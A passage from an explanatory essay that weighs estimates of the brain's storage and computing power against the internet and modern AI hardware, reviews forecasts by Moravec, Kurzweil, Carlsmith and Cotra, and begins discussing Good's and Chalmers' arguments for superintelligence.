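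If a transistor counts as a switch, Koch's figure contradicts Smith's claim, since 10^19 is 80 times 1.25 × 10^17. Koch's higher synapse count gives the brain 10^18 switches, still a tenth of the internet's total. The internet grew between 2010 and 2013, but probably not by enough to make Smith's claim correct. Koch counted only processors, and an ordinary memory chip uses one transistor for every bit, so a gigabyte of memory needs more than 8 billion transistors. A billion computers with one gigabyte each, a modest guess for 2010, would have had about 8 × 10^18 transistors in their memory alone.

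Smith may have meant that the brain's switches outnumber the machines and connections, with each laptop or router counted as one. That is true by a factor of millions, but it compares parts of synapses with whole computers.

Koch's comparison is also uneven because it counts switches for the internet but synapses for the brain. If each synapse has 1,000 switches, the internet has only 10 times as many switches as the brain, rather than 10,000 times as many.

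The internet has grown since Koch gave his figure. Apple said in January 2025 that 2.35 billion of its devices were in use, and the processors in its new phones have each had more than 10 billion transistors since 2020. A billion such phones would have 10^19 transistors, which was Koch's figure for the entire internet.

### How many sizes a synapse can have

The comparison of storage began with a study of rats, *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015), which estimated how many different strengths a synapse can have. Many synapses in the hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories, sit on dendritic spines, which are small protrusions with bulb-shaped heads on the branches through which a neuron receives signals. A synapse on a spine with a larger head is usually stronger, so the study based its estimate on the volume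 of the heads.

Researchers used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres, roughly the volume of a red blood cell, which held 287 complete spines. In a few places, one axon had formed two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses had received the same pulses and belonged to the same receiving cell, so if experience sets a synapse's strength, the two should have ended up equally strong. Any difference between them indicates how precisely the brain can set a synapse's strength. The team found 10 usable pairs in the block and 7 more in tissue from two other rats.

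The volumes within pairs matched closely, with a median ratio of standard deviation to mean of 0.083. When one axon had synapses on two different dendrites, the median ratio was 0.39, and those synapses were no more alike than randomly chosen ones.

The largest spine head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. The team then worked out how many sizes would fit into that range if an observer had to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, a standard threshold in studies of perception:

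$$N = \frac{\ln 60}{\ln(1 + 2 \times 0.083 \times 1.015)} \approx 26$$

The 1.015 comes from the 69% threshold, because 69% of a bell curve lies within 1.015 standard deviations of the mean. Each size is therefore about 17% larger than the one below it. Choosing among 26 sizes takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits.

In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024), Samavat, Bartol and colleagues reanalyzed the original block with a new method. The 2015 calculation assumed that spines fill the whole range of sizes, so it included sizes at which the researchers had found no spines. It was also sensitive to outliers, since adding one unusually large spine from an older study would have raised the count from 26 to 39. The new method sorts the measured spines into bins, and the same outlier raises its count only from 24 to 25.

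With 24 sizes, a synapse could hold at most 4.59 bits. Some sizes are more common than others, which reduces the figure to 4.1 bits. The estimate for this block therefore changed little, although the count of 24 sizes has a standard error of more than 5.

Synapses differ between regions, which is a bigger problem for any estimate of the whole brain. *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses*, a 2018 paper by the same group, reports only 6.5 distinct synapse sizes, or 2.7 bits, in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus. Half an hour after the researchers stimulated the synapses to strengthen them, there were 12.9 sizes, or 3.7 bits. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation*, which uses the group's newer method, reports just 5 sizes in the dentate gyrus, or about 2 bits. Nobody has measured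 enough regions of the human brain to calculate an average.

### From 4.7 bits to a petabyte

In the Salk Institute press release *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought* (2016), Terrence Sejnowski, one of the senior authors on Bartol and colleagues' paper, said the whole brain's capacity was "at least a petabyte, in the same ballpark as the World Wide Web". The paper itself did not estimate this capacity. A petabyte is 1,000 terabytes, or 8 × 10^15 bits.

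At 4.7 bits per synapse, a petabyte requires 1.7 × 10^15 synapses. That is more than the highest total from Nowinski's figures for 86 billion neurons, about 1.3 × 10^15. With Smith's 1.25 × 10^14 synapses for the cortex, the result is

$$\frac{1.25 \times 10^{14} \times 4.7}{8} \approx 7.3 \times 10^{13} \text{ bytes},$$

or about 73 terabytes. If the true average were 2 bits, it would be 31 terabytes. A petabyte is therefore possible only with a very high synapse count, and "at least" seems unjustified.

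The "10 times more" in the press release's title is also doubtful. According to the release, scientists had previously assumed one or two bits per synapse, so 4.7 bits is roughly a two- to fivefold increase. The number of sizes grew about tenfold, but that adds only 3.3 bits, because each extra bit doubles the number of sizes a synapse can represent. The Salk Institute's *Upgrading brain storage* (2024) nevertheless repeats the tenfold claim about information.

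Dix (2005) had already compared the brain with the Web in *the brain and the web*, estimating that each held about half a petabyte. For the brain, he assumed 10 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each, and 40 bits per synapse. Of these, 34 bits identified the neuron at the other end and 6 recorded the strength, so most of the estimate was a list of connections. The strengths alone come to 75 terabytes, almost the same as the 73 terabytes above.

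The size of the Web depends just as much on what one counts. Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages for researchers, typically collected a little over 2 billion pages a month in 2025, or around 400 terabytes uncompressed. The Internet Archive, which keeps old versions of pages, reached a trillion pages in October 2025 and holds about 100 petabytes of them. Seventy-three terabytes is roughly a fifth of one monthly crawl but less than a thousandth of the archive.

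It is also unclear how much of the 73 terabytes a brain could use. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that counting a synapse's possible states gives only an upper limit, which an ideal observer could reach by inspecting the synapse directly. A brain has to retrieve the information through the firing of neurons. The Hopfield network, a standard simplified model of memory, can recover about 0.14 bits per connection. If the cortex worked the same way, it could recover only about 2 of the 73 terabytes.

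Real synapses also need many pulses to convey their strength accurately, whereas a computer can read a stored number at once. Bartol and colleagues calculate that a synapse that releases its chemical signal in response to one pulse in five would need 581 pulses to average out the randomness to the precision they measured. At one pulse a second, that takes almost ten minutes.

The estimate could also be too low. It leaves out information stored in the pattern of connections between neurons, and any that a synapse holds chemically without changing size. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) reports that there was no general framework for measuring what a network stores in its connections, and develops one for a simple type of memory network. Until such a framework works for real brains, 73 terabytes is best read as the space needed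 to record the strengths of the cortex's synapses, assuming they all resemble those in one small block of rat hippocampus.

### A zettabyte of pictures

The largest of the four numbers comes from a piece of human cortex about half the size of a grain of rice, which surgeons removed while operating on a patient with epilepsy. *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* (Jain, 2024) describes how Jeff Lichtman's laboratory at Harvard cut it into more than 5,000 slices, each about 30 nanometres thick, and photographed them with an electron microscope. Google's software then aligned the images and traced the cells. The sample of about one cubic millimetre contained roughly 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

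Most of the scan's data size follows from its resolution. Each pixel covers 4 nanometres, according to Google's *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex* (2021). A full cubic millimetre contains about 2 × 10^15 blocks of 4 by 4 by 30 nanometres, or about 2 petabytes at one byte per block. Any other material scanned at this resolution would produce about as much data per cubic millimetre before compression.

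The sample is about one-millionth of a human brain, so imaging a whole brain in the same way would need about 1.4 million petabytes, or 1.4 zettabytes. Lichtman gave CNN the round figure of 1 zettabyte. Citing the network company Cisco, CNN noted that the internet carried about that much data in all of 2016. A Google publicity piece, *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds* (Marini, 2024), gives "as much as a zettabyte" in its text but hundreds of exabytes in a chart (an exabyte is a thousandth of a zettabyte). The difference isn't important for an extrapolation from one-millionth of a brain.

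Internet traffic has since grown well beyond this figure. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated 2024 traffic at roughly 7 zettabytes. Cloudflare, a company that handles a large share of web traffic, measured growth of 19% in 2025. At that rate, traffic in 2025 would be a little over 8 zettabytes, about the amount of data in the images of six brains.

Traffic is also an odd thing to compare with stored images. If a million people stream the same film, the traffic includes it a million times, but a server may need to store only one copy.

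### Why the answer depends on the unit

Two proposed measures of a human brain, a petabyte and a zettabyte, differ by a factor of a million. The difference is easier to understand per synapse. The cortex sample has 1.4 petabytes of data for 150 million synapses, or about 9.3 million bytes each. Nowinski's bare list of connections needs only 14 bytes per synapse, ten to identify the two neurons and four to identify the points where they meet. The strength of a synapse takes 4.7 bits, less than one byte.

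| What is stored | Space per synapse | Space for 1.25 × 10^14 synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | 4.7 bits | 73 terabytes |
| List of connections | 14 bytes | 1.75 petabytes |
| Raw images | 9.3 million bytes | 1.2 zettabytes |

The brain is the same size in every row. Only someone tracing the wiring needs the images, and once the software has finished, the list of connections takes up about 1.5 millionths of the space the images do. Halving each block's width, height and depth would produce eight times as much image data for the same brain.

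Comparing connections gives yet another result, which depends on what counts as a connection. If 30 billion phones, computers and other devices are online and each has two links to the network, the internet has 60 billion links, far fewer than the brain's synapses, which number at least 100 trillion. But any computer on the internet can in principle send a message to any other, and ten billion computers form about 5 × 10^19 possible pairs, far more than the number of synapses.

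The storage figures are useful for one of the three predictions, mind uploading, because they suggest that disk space for the finished map is not a serious obstacle. Nowinski calculates that the supercomputer *Frontier* could already store the connections of 86 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. Storing all the raw images would be much harder, though engineers might process them in batches and discard each batch afterward.

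These figures are based on the assumption that a list of connections and their strengths is enough for an emulation, which is a version of claim (c). *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) says that a purely structural map gives an incomplete picture of how a brain works. Anatomical images mostly don't show types of receptors and ion channels, or chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, which can change how a whole circuit behaves without visibly altering its wiring. An emulation that had to include these would need more storage, but nobody knows how much more.

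### Complexity and integration

Koch said that whether the internet was more complex than a brain depended on how integrated the internet was, and he did not think his count of transistors settled the question. The brain's cells are connected all the time, whereas computers on the internet use packet switching. They cut messages into small packets, which routers pass along shared lines, so a computer exchanges data with one computer for a moment and then with others.

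Distance also limits integration. Dix estimated that a neuron might respond to 10,000 others about 100 times a second. He calculated that computers in a worldwide network could respond to one another at most about 10 times a second, because signals cannot travel faster than light.

Koch said in a 2013 interview that it feels like something to be the internet. He was relying on integrated information theory, but the theory seems to count against his claim. In the same interview, he explained that two people in conversation do not form a single conscious mind because they affect each other far less than the cells inside each brain do. The parts of a laptop also affect one another far more than they affect a laptop in another country, so the theory gives little reason to expect one mind across the network. In the abstract of his later CBMM talk, Koch writes that, according to the theory, conventional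 computers experience nothing. If that is right, adding more ordinary transistors would not make the internet conscious.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci criticised an earlier version of Koch's argument in an essay on Science 2.0. Koch had told the journalist Dan Falk that the internet was complex enough that it could in principle be conscious. Pigliucci asked which principle Koch meant, and pointed out that if complexity were enough, ecosystems should be conscious too. He concluded that neither complexity nor computing ability alone explains consciousness.

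Koch has an answer about ecosystems. He told WIRED that their parts, like two people talking, interact too weakly. But that answer depends on integration rather than the number of transistors, which would stay the same if every wired and wireless network connection were cut.

Pigliucci also argues that the material matters, because a simulation of photosynthesis makes no sugar. This argument has the same weakness as Searle's stomach example, but Pigliucci's objection to counting doesn't depend on it. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who didn't think living material was necessary, told Falk that the internet's architecture made consciousness "unlikely in the extreme". The physicist Sean Carroll thought the internet could have the computing capacity of a conscious brain, but saw nothing comparable to the natural selection that shaped real brains.

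The brain itself is a good test of how much we can learn from these totals. People can lose the cerebellum and remain conscious, yet Nowinski calculates that, with 10,000 synapses per neuron, it accounts for 4.8 of the 6 petabytes needed to list the brain's connections. This probably exaggerates the cerebellum's share, because he gives every neuron the same number of synapses.

Totals are also a poor guide to intelligence. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, and most of them are in the cerebellum, as in humans. The internet had passed the brain by Koch's count by 2013, but this did not make it reason. Engineers have since built reasoning machines by training particular programs on particular computers. Forecasters usually estimate how much hardware such a machine needs by comparing the speeds of brains and computers.

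## Estimates of the brain's computing power and the forecasts built on them

Engineers measure a computer's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Each operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. Neurons don't seem to do arithmetic in that form, so researchers can't measure a brain's FLOP/s directly. Instead, they estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do what the brain does.

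The most common method multiplies the number of synapses, the number of signals each receives per second, and the number of operations needed to model the effect of one signal. With 10^14 synapses, one signal a second and one operation per signal, the result is 10^14 FLOP/s. All three numbers are uncertain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed such estimates and found results from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second, mostly because people had assumed different synapse counts and firing rates. The estimates share one basic approach, so if that approach is wrong, all of them are unreliable.

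### Scaling up from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power without counting synapses. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did something similar.

1. A million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each one reports edges or movement in its own patch of the image, about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
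2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10^14 instructions a second.

The third step is the least secure. By Moravec's own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Scaling by neuron count instead of volume would have given him a factor of 1,000 and an estimate of 10^12. Carlsmith considered volume, mass, neurons, synapses and energy use, and got factors from 1,000 to a million.

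The second step probably produces an underestimate, because the retina not only detects edges and movement but also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adapts to different lighting. Artificial networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells suggest 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, and therefore 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain. But those networks may use far more computing than the retina's work requires, and Carlsmith gives them little weight.

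Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, but he gave no independent reason for that fraction, so the comparison is weak support for his estimate. The speed a chess machine needs also depends on its program. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires, playing at grandmaster level while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with about 200 million for Deep Blue.

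Moravec based his date on the price of computers. He expected supercomputers to pass 10^14 within a decade, but thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. He argued that human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computer performance had been doubling every one to two years, and on that trend he expected suitable machines in the 2020s.

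### Kurzweil's figures

Kurzweil has published several estimates, and Carlsmith's review lists most of them. In 1999 he multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations a second, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. The 200 is based on the time a connection takes to reset, about five milliseconds, but neurons in the cortex typically fire far less often than 200 times a second.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil also scaled up from models of small regions, as Moravec had. He estimated 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain from a model of how it locates sounds, and 10^15 from a simulation of part of the cerebellum. He used 10^16 as a cautious figure for matching what the brain does, but allowed up to 10^19 for a copy of one person's personality, assuming that each signal at a synapse might take 1,000 calculations to model. By 2012 one of his estimates was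 down to 10^14, and he used that figure again in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

### How the requirement grows with detail

Kurzweil's higher figure is for an emulation. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. They multiplied the number of quantities the model tracks by the operations per update and the updates per second. One version tracks 100 chemicals in each of 10^16 small compartments of the brain's cells. It updates each quantity 10,000 times a second, using 1,000 operations per update, so it needs 10^25 FLOP/s.

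The years below are when Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy enough speed. The earlier years are based on the price trend for supercomputers, and the later years on the price trend for ordinary computers.

| What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Earliest years |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 or 2023 |
| Firing of individual neurons | 10^18 | 2019 or 2042 |
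| Electrical state of each part of each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 or 2068 |
| Chemicals of the cell's metabolism | 10^25 | 2044 or 2087 |
| Proteins as well | 10^26 | 2048 or 2093 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052 or 2100 |
| Where those complexes are | 10^30 | 2063 or 2119 |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 | 2111 or 2201 |

The requirement rises by 28 powers of ten from the top row to the bottom, but the forecast gets later by only one or two centuries because Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that prices would keep falling exponentially. Each extra power of ten therefore added only 3.7 or 6.4 years. The entries are rough, and Carlsmith points out that the table gives 10^18 for individual neurons where the method used elsewhere in it would give 10^19.

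The right row depends on how much detail a model can leave out, which is the question behind claim (c). A 2007 workshop on brain emulation drew people who took the idea seriously. In an informal poll, they placed the necessary level of detail somewhere between individual neurons and metabolism, and the estimates in those two rows differ by a factor of 10 million.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know when AI might match people. He tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the human brain can, given the right software, and consulted more than 30 experts.

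Carlsmith relied most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which models the signals that cells send one another. He reasoned that processes inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends. He assumed 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 pulses a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 pulses arriving at synapses every second. At 1 to 100 operations per pulse, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Dividing this among 10^11 neurons gives 100 to a million FLOP/s to compute whether each neuron fires. The top of that range would be enough to run a simple version of the Hodgkin-Huxley equations for every neuron, which Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think unnecessary.

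Carlsmith thinks the range probably also covers learning and the brain's less familiar signals, such as nitric oxide, because these processes are mostly slower, less precise in where they act, or rarer than ordinary pulses. But he treats learning as a large source of uncertainty. An artificial network trained to imitate one detailed model neuron needs so much computing that a brain built from such networks might take 10^21 FLOP/s.

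The functional method applies Moravec's approach to other parts of the brain. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories needs about 10^9 operations per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s to keep up with a person recognising ten images a second. Carlsmith assumed that fully matching human performance would take 100 times more computation, and that the task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain. These assumptions give 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls the inputs "very made-up", and other plausible choices give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17.

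The limit method uses the brain's energy supply. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. An ordinary floating-point operation erases at least one bit, so a conventional computer running on 20 watts at that temperature could do at most about 7 × 10^21 of them a second. A computer might need more than this to match the brain, since the brain's operations may be quite different and it is possible in theory to compute while erasing very little. Several of the experts were nevertheless confident that the true requirement is well below this figure.

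Finally, the communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. The research group AI Impacts estimated the rate at which signals cross the brain's connections, then multiplied it by the ratio of calculation to communication in eight supercomputers. This gave 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith did not check the estimate. It assumes that a brain has the same ratio as a supercomputer, which need not be true.

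Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, and put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is necessary below 10%. He acknowledged that the experts he reached may have leaned towards low figures. The methods are also less independent than they look, because the estimates based on the retina, the visual cortex and the whole-brain count all depend on guesses about how much of a neuron's activity matters.

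### Why matching may be cheaper than emulating

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions a second allows 1,000 per neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He assumed that efficient programs would instead reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons at a time, without modelling each one.

Emulating a brain can take far more computing than the task the brain is doing, and arithmetic is an extreme case. Moravec estimated that a person can follow a computer's instructions at a rate of less than one per second, so even the cheapest pocket calculator is much faster at long division. A computer that emulated the person's brain during the division would need perhaps 10^18 FLOP/s and would get the answer no sooner than the person did. Most of that computing would go into reproducing the brain's particular way of dividing, along with everything else the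 brain was doing at the time.

Carlsmith makes a similar point by comparing the brain to an old bridge. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough to cross the river, but a better design might need far fewer. His figures are amounts of computing power that should be enough to match the brain's abilities, and the minimum could be much lower. On the other hand, brains use a lot of energy, and evolution had a long time to make them efficient. One of his advisers, Paul Christiano, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the best possible and use most of its resources. These could include recognising faces or planning a conversation, though clearly not arithmetic.

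The two kinds of estimate therefore apply to different predictions. Superintelligence needs only enough computing power to match and exceed what brains do. Mind uploading needs an emulation, which could require the computing power in the second row of the table or any row below it. Carlsmith also states that his figures don't address consciousness or personal identity.

### From speeds to dates

Kurzweil based his 2029 date for human-level AI on a hardware forecast and a software forecast. He expected that $1,000 would buy a computer matching the brain's computing speed by about 2020. He also expected neuroscientists to model the brain's regions during the 2020s in enough detail for engineers to copy the brain's methods, and a machine to pass as human in conversation by 2029.

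Kurzweil's 2045 date for the Singularity comes from a larger calculation. He expected that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations a second and the world would spend about $10^12 a year on computing. That spending would buy 10^35 calculations a second. Ten billion human brains at 10^16 each come to 10^26, so each year's new machines would have a billion times the computing capacity of humanity. Kurzweil placed the Singularity at this point, but nothing in the arithmetic makes a billion more significant than a thousand, and choosing a thousand would have made the date much earlier.

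Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, reports that Kurzweil's 2024 book keeps both dates, although his figure for the brain had fallen a hundredfold by then. Orf also says Kurzweil tied 2029 to machines capable of a trillion operations a second. In 1999, Kurzweil's figure for the brain was 20,000 times that.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, tried to include the computing needed to create the software. Developers make modern AI systems by training them, which takes far more computing than running them. One image classifier in Carlsmith's report uses about 10^10 operations per image but took 10^19 to train. Cotra therefore asked how much computing it would take to train "transformative" AI, roughly, AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

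Cotra used several biological quantities as guesses, or "anchors". The lowest was the computing a brain does while a person grows up. At 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that is 10^24 operations. The highest was all the computing done by animal brains during evolution. In between was the computing needed to train artificial networks of roughly the brain's power, which depended on whether they had to learn tasks lasting seconds or years. She weighted the anchors, then estimated when developers would be able to afford that much computing, given growing budgets, cheaper chips and more efficient training methods. According to *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022), the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

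### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, thought the whole approach was a mistake. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he imagines arguing with Moravec in 1988, when Moravec expected human-level AI around 2010, and then with later forecasters who made the same kind of argument.

Yudkowsky's main point is that machines need not use computing power as brains do. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would infer that human-level AI should arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that computers and brains turn energy into thought in different ways. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of operations per second. How many operations a task takes depends on the method, and forecasters didn't know what method would produce human-level AI. He expected that well before 2050, researchers would find new methods that would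 make the old calculations irrelevant.

Defenders of Cotra's model replied that it was meant to set an upper limit on the date more than to predict it. If training a brain-sized network by known methods would be affordable by the 2050s, a better method could only bring the date forward. This is fair, but it means that 2052 was a poor middle estimate, because it left out the discoveries most likely to make AI arrive sooner. The reply also depends on known methods working at all given enough computing, which was the main point in dispute.

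Scott Alexander, an American blogger, returned to the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He wrote that the change of method Yudkowsky expected hadn't come, and that developers had mostly improved AI by training similar networks with more computing power, as Cotra assumed. But AI had improved much faster than her model predicted, so Yudkowsky was closer on the date.

Alexander attributes most of the error to Cotra's estimate of how quickly training methods would improve. Her model had them becoming about 30% more efficient each year, but the research group Epoch AI later measured a threefold annual improvement. Together with the growth in computing itself, this made the resources for training grow 10.7-fold a year, compared with about 3.6-fold in her model and a 2023 successor. Growing by twelve powers of ten, roughly the growth her model required, takes almost 22 years at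 the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one.

Cotra based her figure mainly on a study of image classifiers, then lowered it because she suspected that progress on broader tasks would be slower. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Better neuroscience wouldn't have prevented the error, because it had nothing to do with brains.

### The estimates against the machines of 2026

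A single chip now reaches the speeds these forecasters hoped for. Nvidia's B200 performs 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, according to *AI CHIP WARS* (2026), which makes it about 2.3 times as fast as its predecessor, the H100. It reaches 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s on less precise 4-bit numbers, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. By Carlsmith's central judgement, one H100 is probably fast enough to match a human brain, and a B200 is more than 20 times as fast as Moravec's estimate requires.

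Matching the brain would require memory as well as speed. Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 100 terabytes, allowing one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses. A B200 has 180 gigabytes, so holding that much would take more than 550 of them. Engineers have found that memory limits AI as well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a new index that rates chips on memory and communication as well as FLOP/s. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

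The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI lists is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, or 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. At Carlsmith's central figure, this matches the computing power of 1.5 million brains. It could run about 1,500 emulations at Sandberg and Bostrom's level of individual neurons, but it has only a seventh of the computing power needed for one emulation that tracked the electrical state of each part of each neuron. The site's computers draw 1,246 megawatts, so they perform about 2.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s for every 20 watts. If the brain really does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it is about 40 times more efficient.

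Training runs have also passed the lowest of Cotra's anchors, the 10^24 operations estimated for a human upbringing. The largest run for which Epoch AI gives a figure, which trained the language model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 500 times as many. Colossus 2 could in theory do 10^24 operations in about 11 minutes. Grok 4 still couldn't do everything an adult can, so either current training methods are much less efficient than a child's learning or 10^15 operations per second is too low an estimate for the brain. The lifetime anchor also leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain a child starts with.

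### Which forecasts held up

Moravec's hardware forecast was nearly right. In 2008 the Roadrunner supercomputer passed 10^15 FLOP/s, ten times his requirement, within the decade he had allowed. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so $1,000 bought about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a little under half his requirement. Gaming cards provide more computing power per dollar. He also expected learning to replace hand-written rules as computers got faster, and companies to train a system once on a large machine and then copy it, as developers now do.

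But Roadrunner is also evidence that a lack of brain-equivalent hardware is not the main obstacle. For more than a decade after 2008, the fastest computers exceeded Moravec's figure, yet nobody could make them think like people. Cheaper chips helped because they let researchers train much larger networks, though this cost far more than $1,000.

Kurzweil was too optimistic about prices. In 2025, $1,000 bought 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about 1/250 of the 10^16 he had expected around 2020. Lowering his figure for the brain to 10^14 closed most of that gap. His 2029 date looks much more plausible than it did in 1999, and AI systems can already do many tasks that take a person a working day. If the date proves right, it will be for a different reason from the one he gave in 2005, when he expected the software to come from working out how each region of the brain operates. Developers instead trained networks,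 which only slightly resemble real neurons, on enormous amounts of text and other data.

Carlsmith's judgement is harder to test, because no one has built a system that does everything a brain does. Language models suggest, however, that a good deal of intellectual work takes less than 10^15 FLOP/s. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter, or adjustable number, for each word fragment it writes. One that uses 100 billion parameters at a time and writes 50 fragments a second needs only about 10^13 FLOP/s, a hundredth of Carlsmith's central figure. Sandberg and Bostrom's table contains no predictions about such systems, and its hardware dates are only the earliest at which emulation could arrive. The price forecast in its second row, based on the supercomputer trend, was too early. It had $1 million buying 10^18 FLOP/s by 2019, but at H100 prices that sum bought only about 4 ×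 10^16 FLOP/s in 2025.

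## Whether superintelligence depends on the brain being a computer

The usual definition of superintelligence covers only what a system can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, leaves open whether the system would be a digital computer, a network of computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue, and whether it would be conscious. So the prediction doesn't require that brains compute. A few arguments for it don't need the brain at all, but many use the brain as proof that a physical thing can be intelligent or as a design for engineers to copy.

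### Good's intelligence explosion

The best-known argument that machines could surpass human intelligence comes from the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

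Good made this argument without mentioning the brain, but he drew on the brain to explain where the first machine would come from. He thought its designers would have to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, and he spent much of the paper on a theory of how groups of neurons store memories and meanings. He expected the machine to contain a vast artificial neural network and to learn from reinforcement, much as a child does. He estimated that simulating every neuron might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per neuron. He didn't try to guess how later machines would work, because other machines would design them.

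In 1962 B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since there was already an easier way to make human brains. I. J. Good answered that if such a machine were possible, one costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. He gave no evidence for this and said little about the step from matching people to surpassing them.

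### From human level to far beyond it

Chalmers divides the argument into stages. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is superintelligence, which he suggests might be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Whether AI leads to AI+ depends on how people make it. Chalmers calls a method extendible if developers can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning looks extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Brain emulation doesn't, because beyond a certain point a more accurate emulation is only a better copy of the same person. So emulation, the method that relies most on the brain, gives the least reason to expect intelligence above human level. Emulations might still lead to AI+ indirectly, for instance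 if thousands of them worked on AI research at high speed.

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gain starts at 10% and halves with each generation, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

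Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but expects the thesis to hold well enough. He points out that Turing designed a computer and the average person does not, even though their minds differ only modestly. This is a single example, and Turing built on other logicians' work.

The argument does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. It requires an ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, and a link between that ability and the ones people care about. The link could fail, because machines might become extremely good at programming without becoming much better at science or diplomacy.

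### Faster parts and more copies

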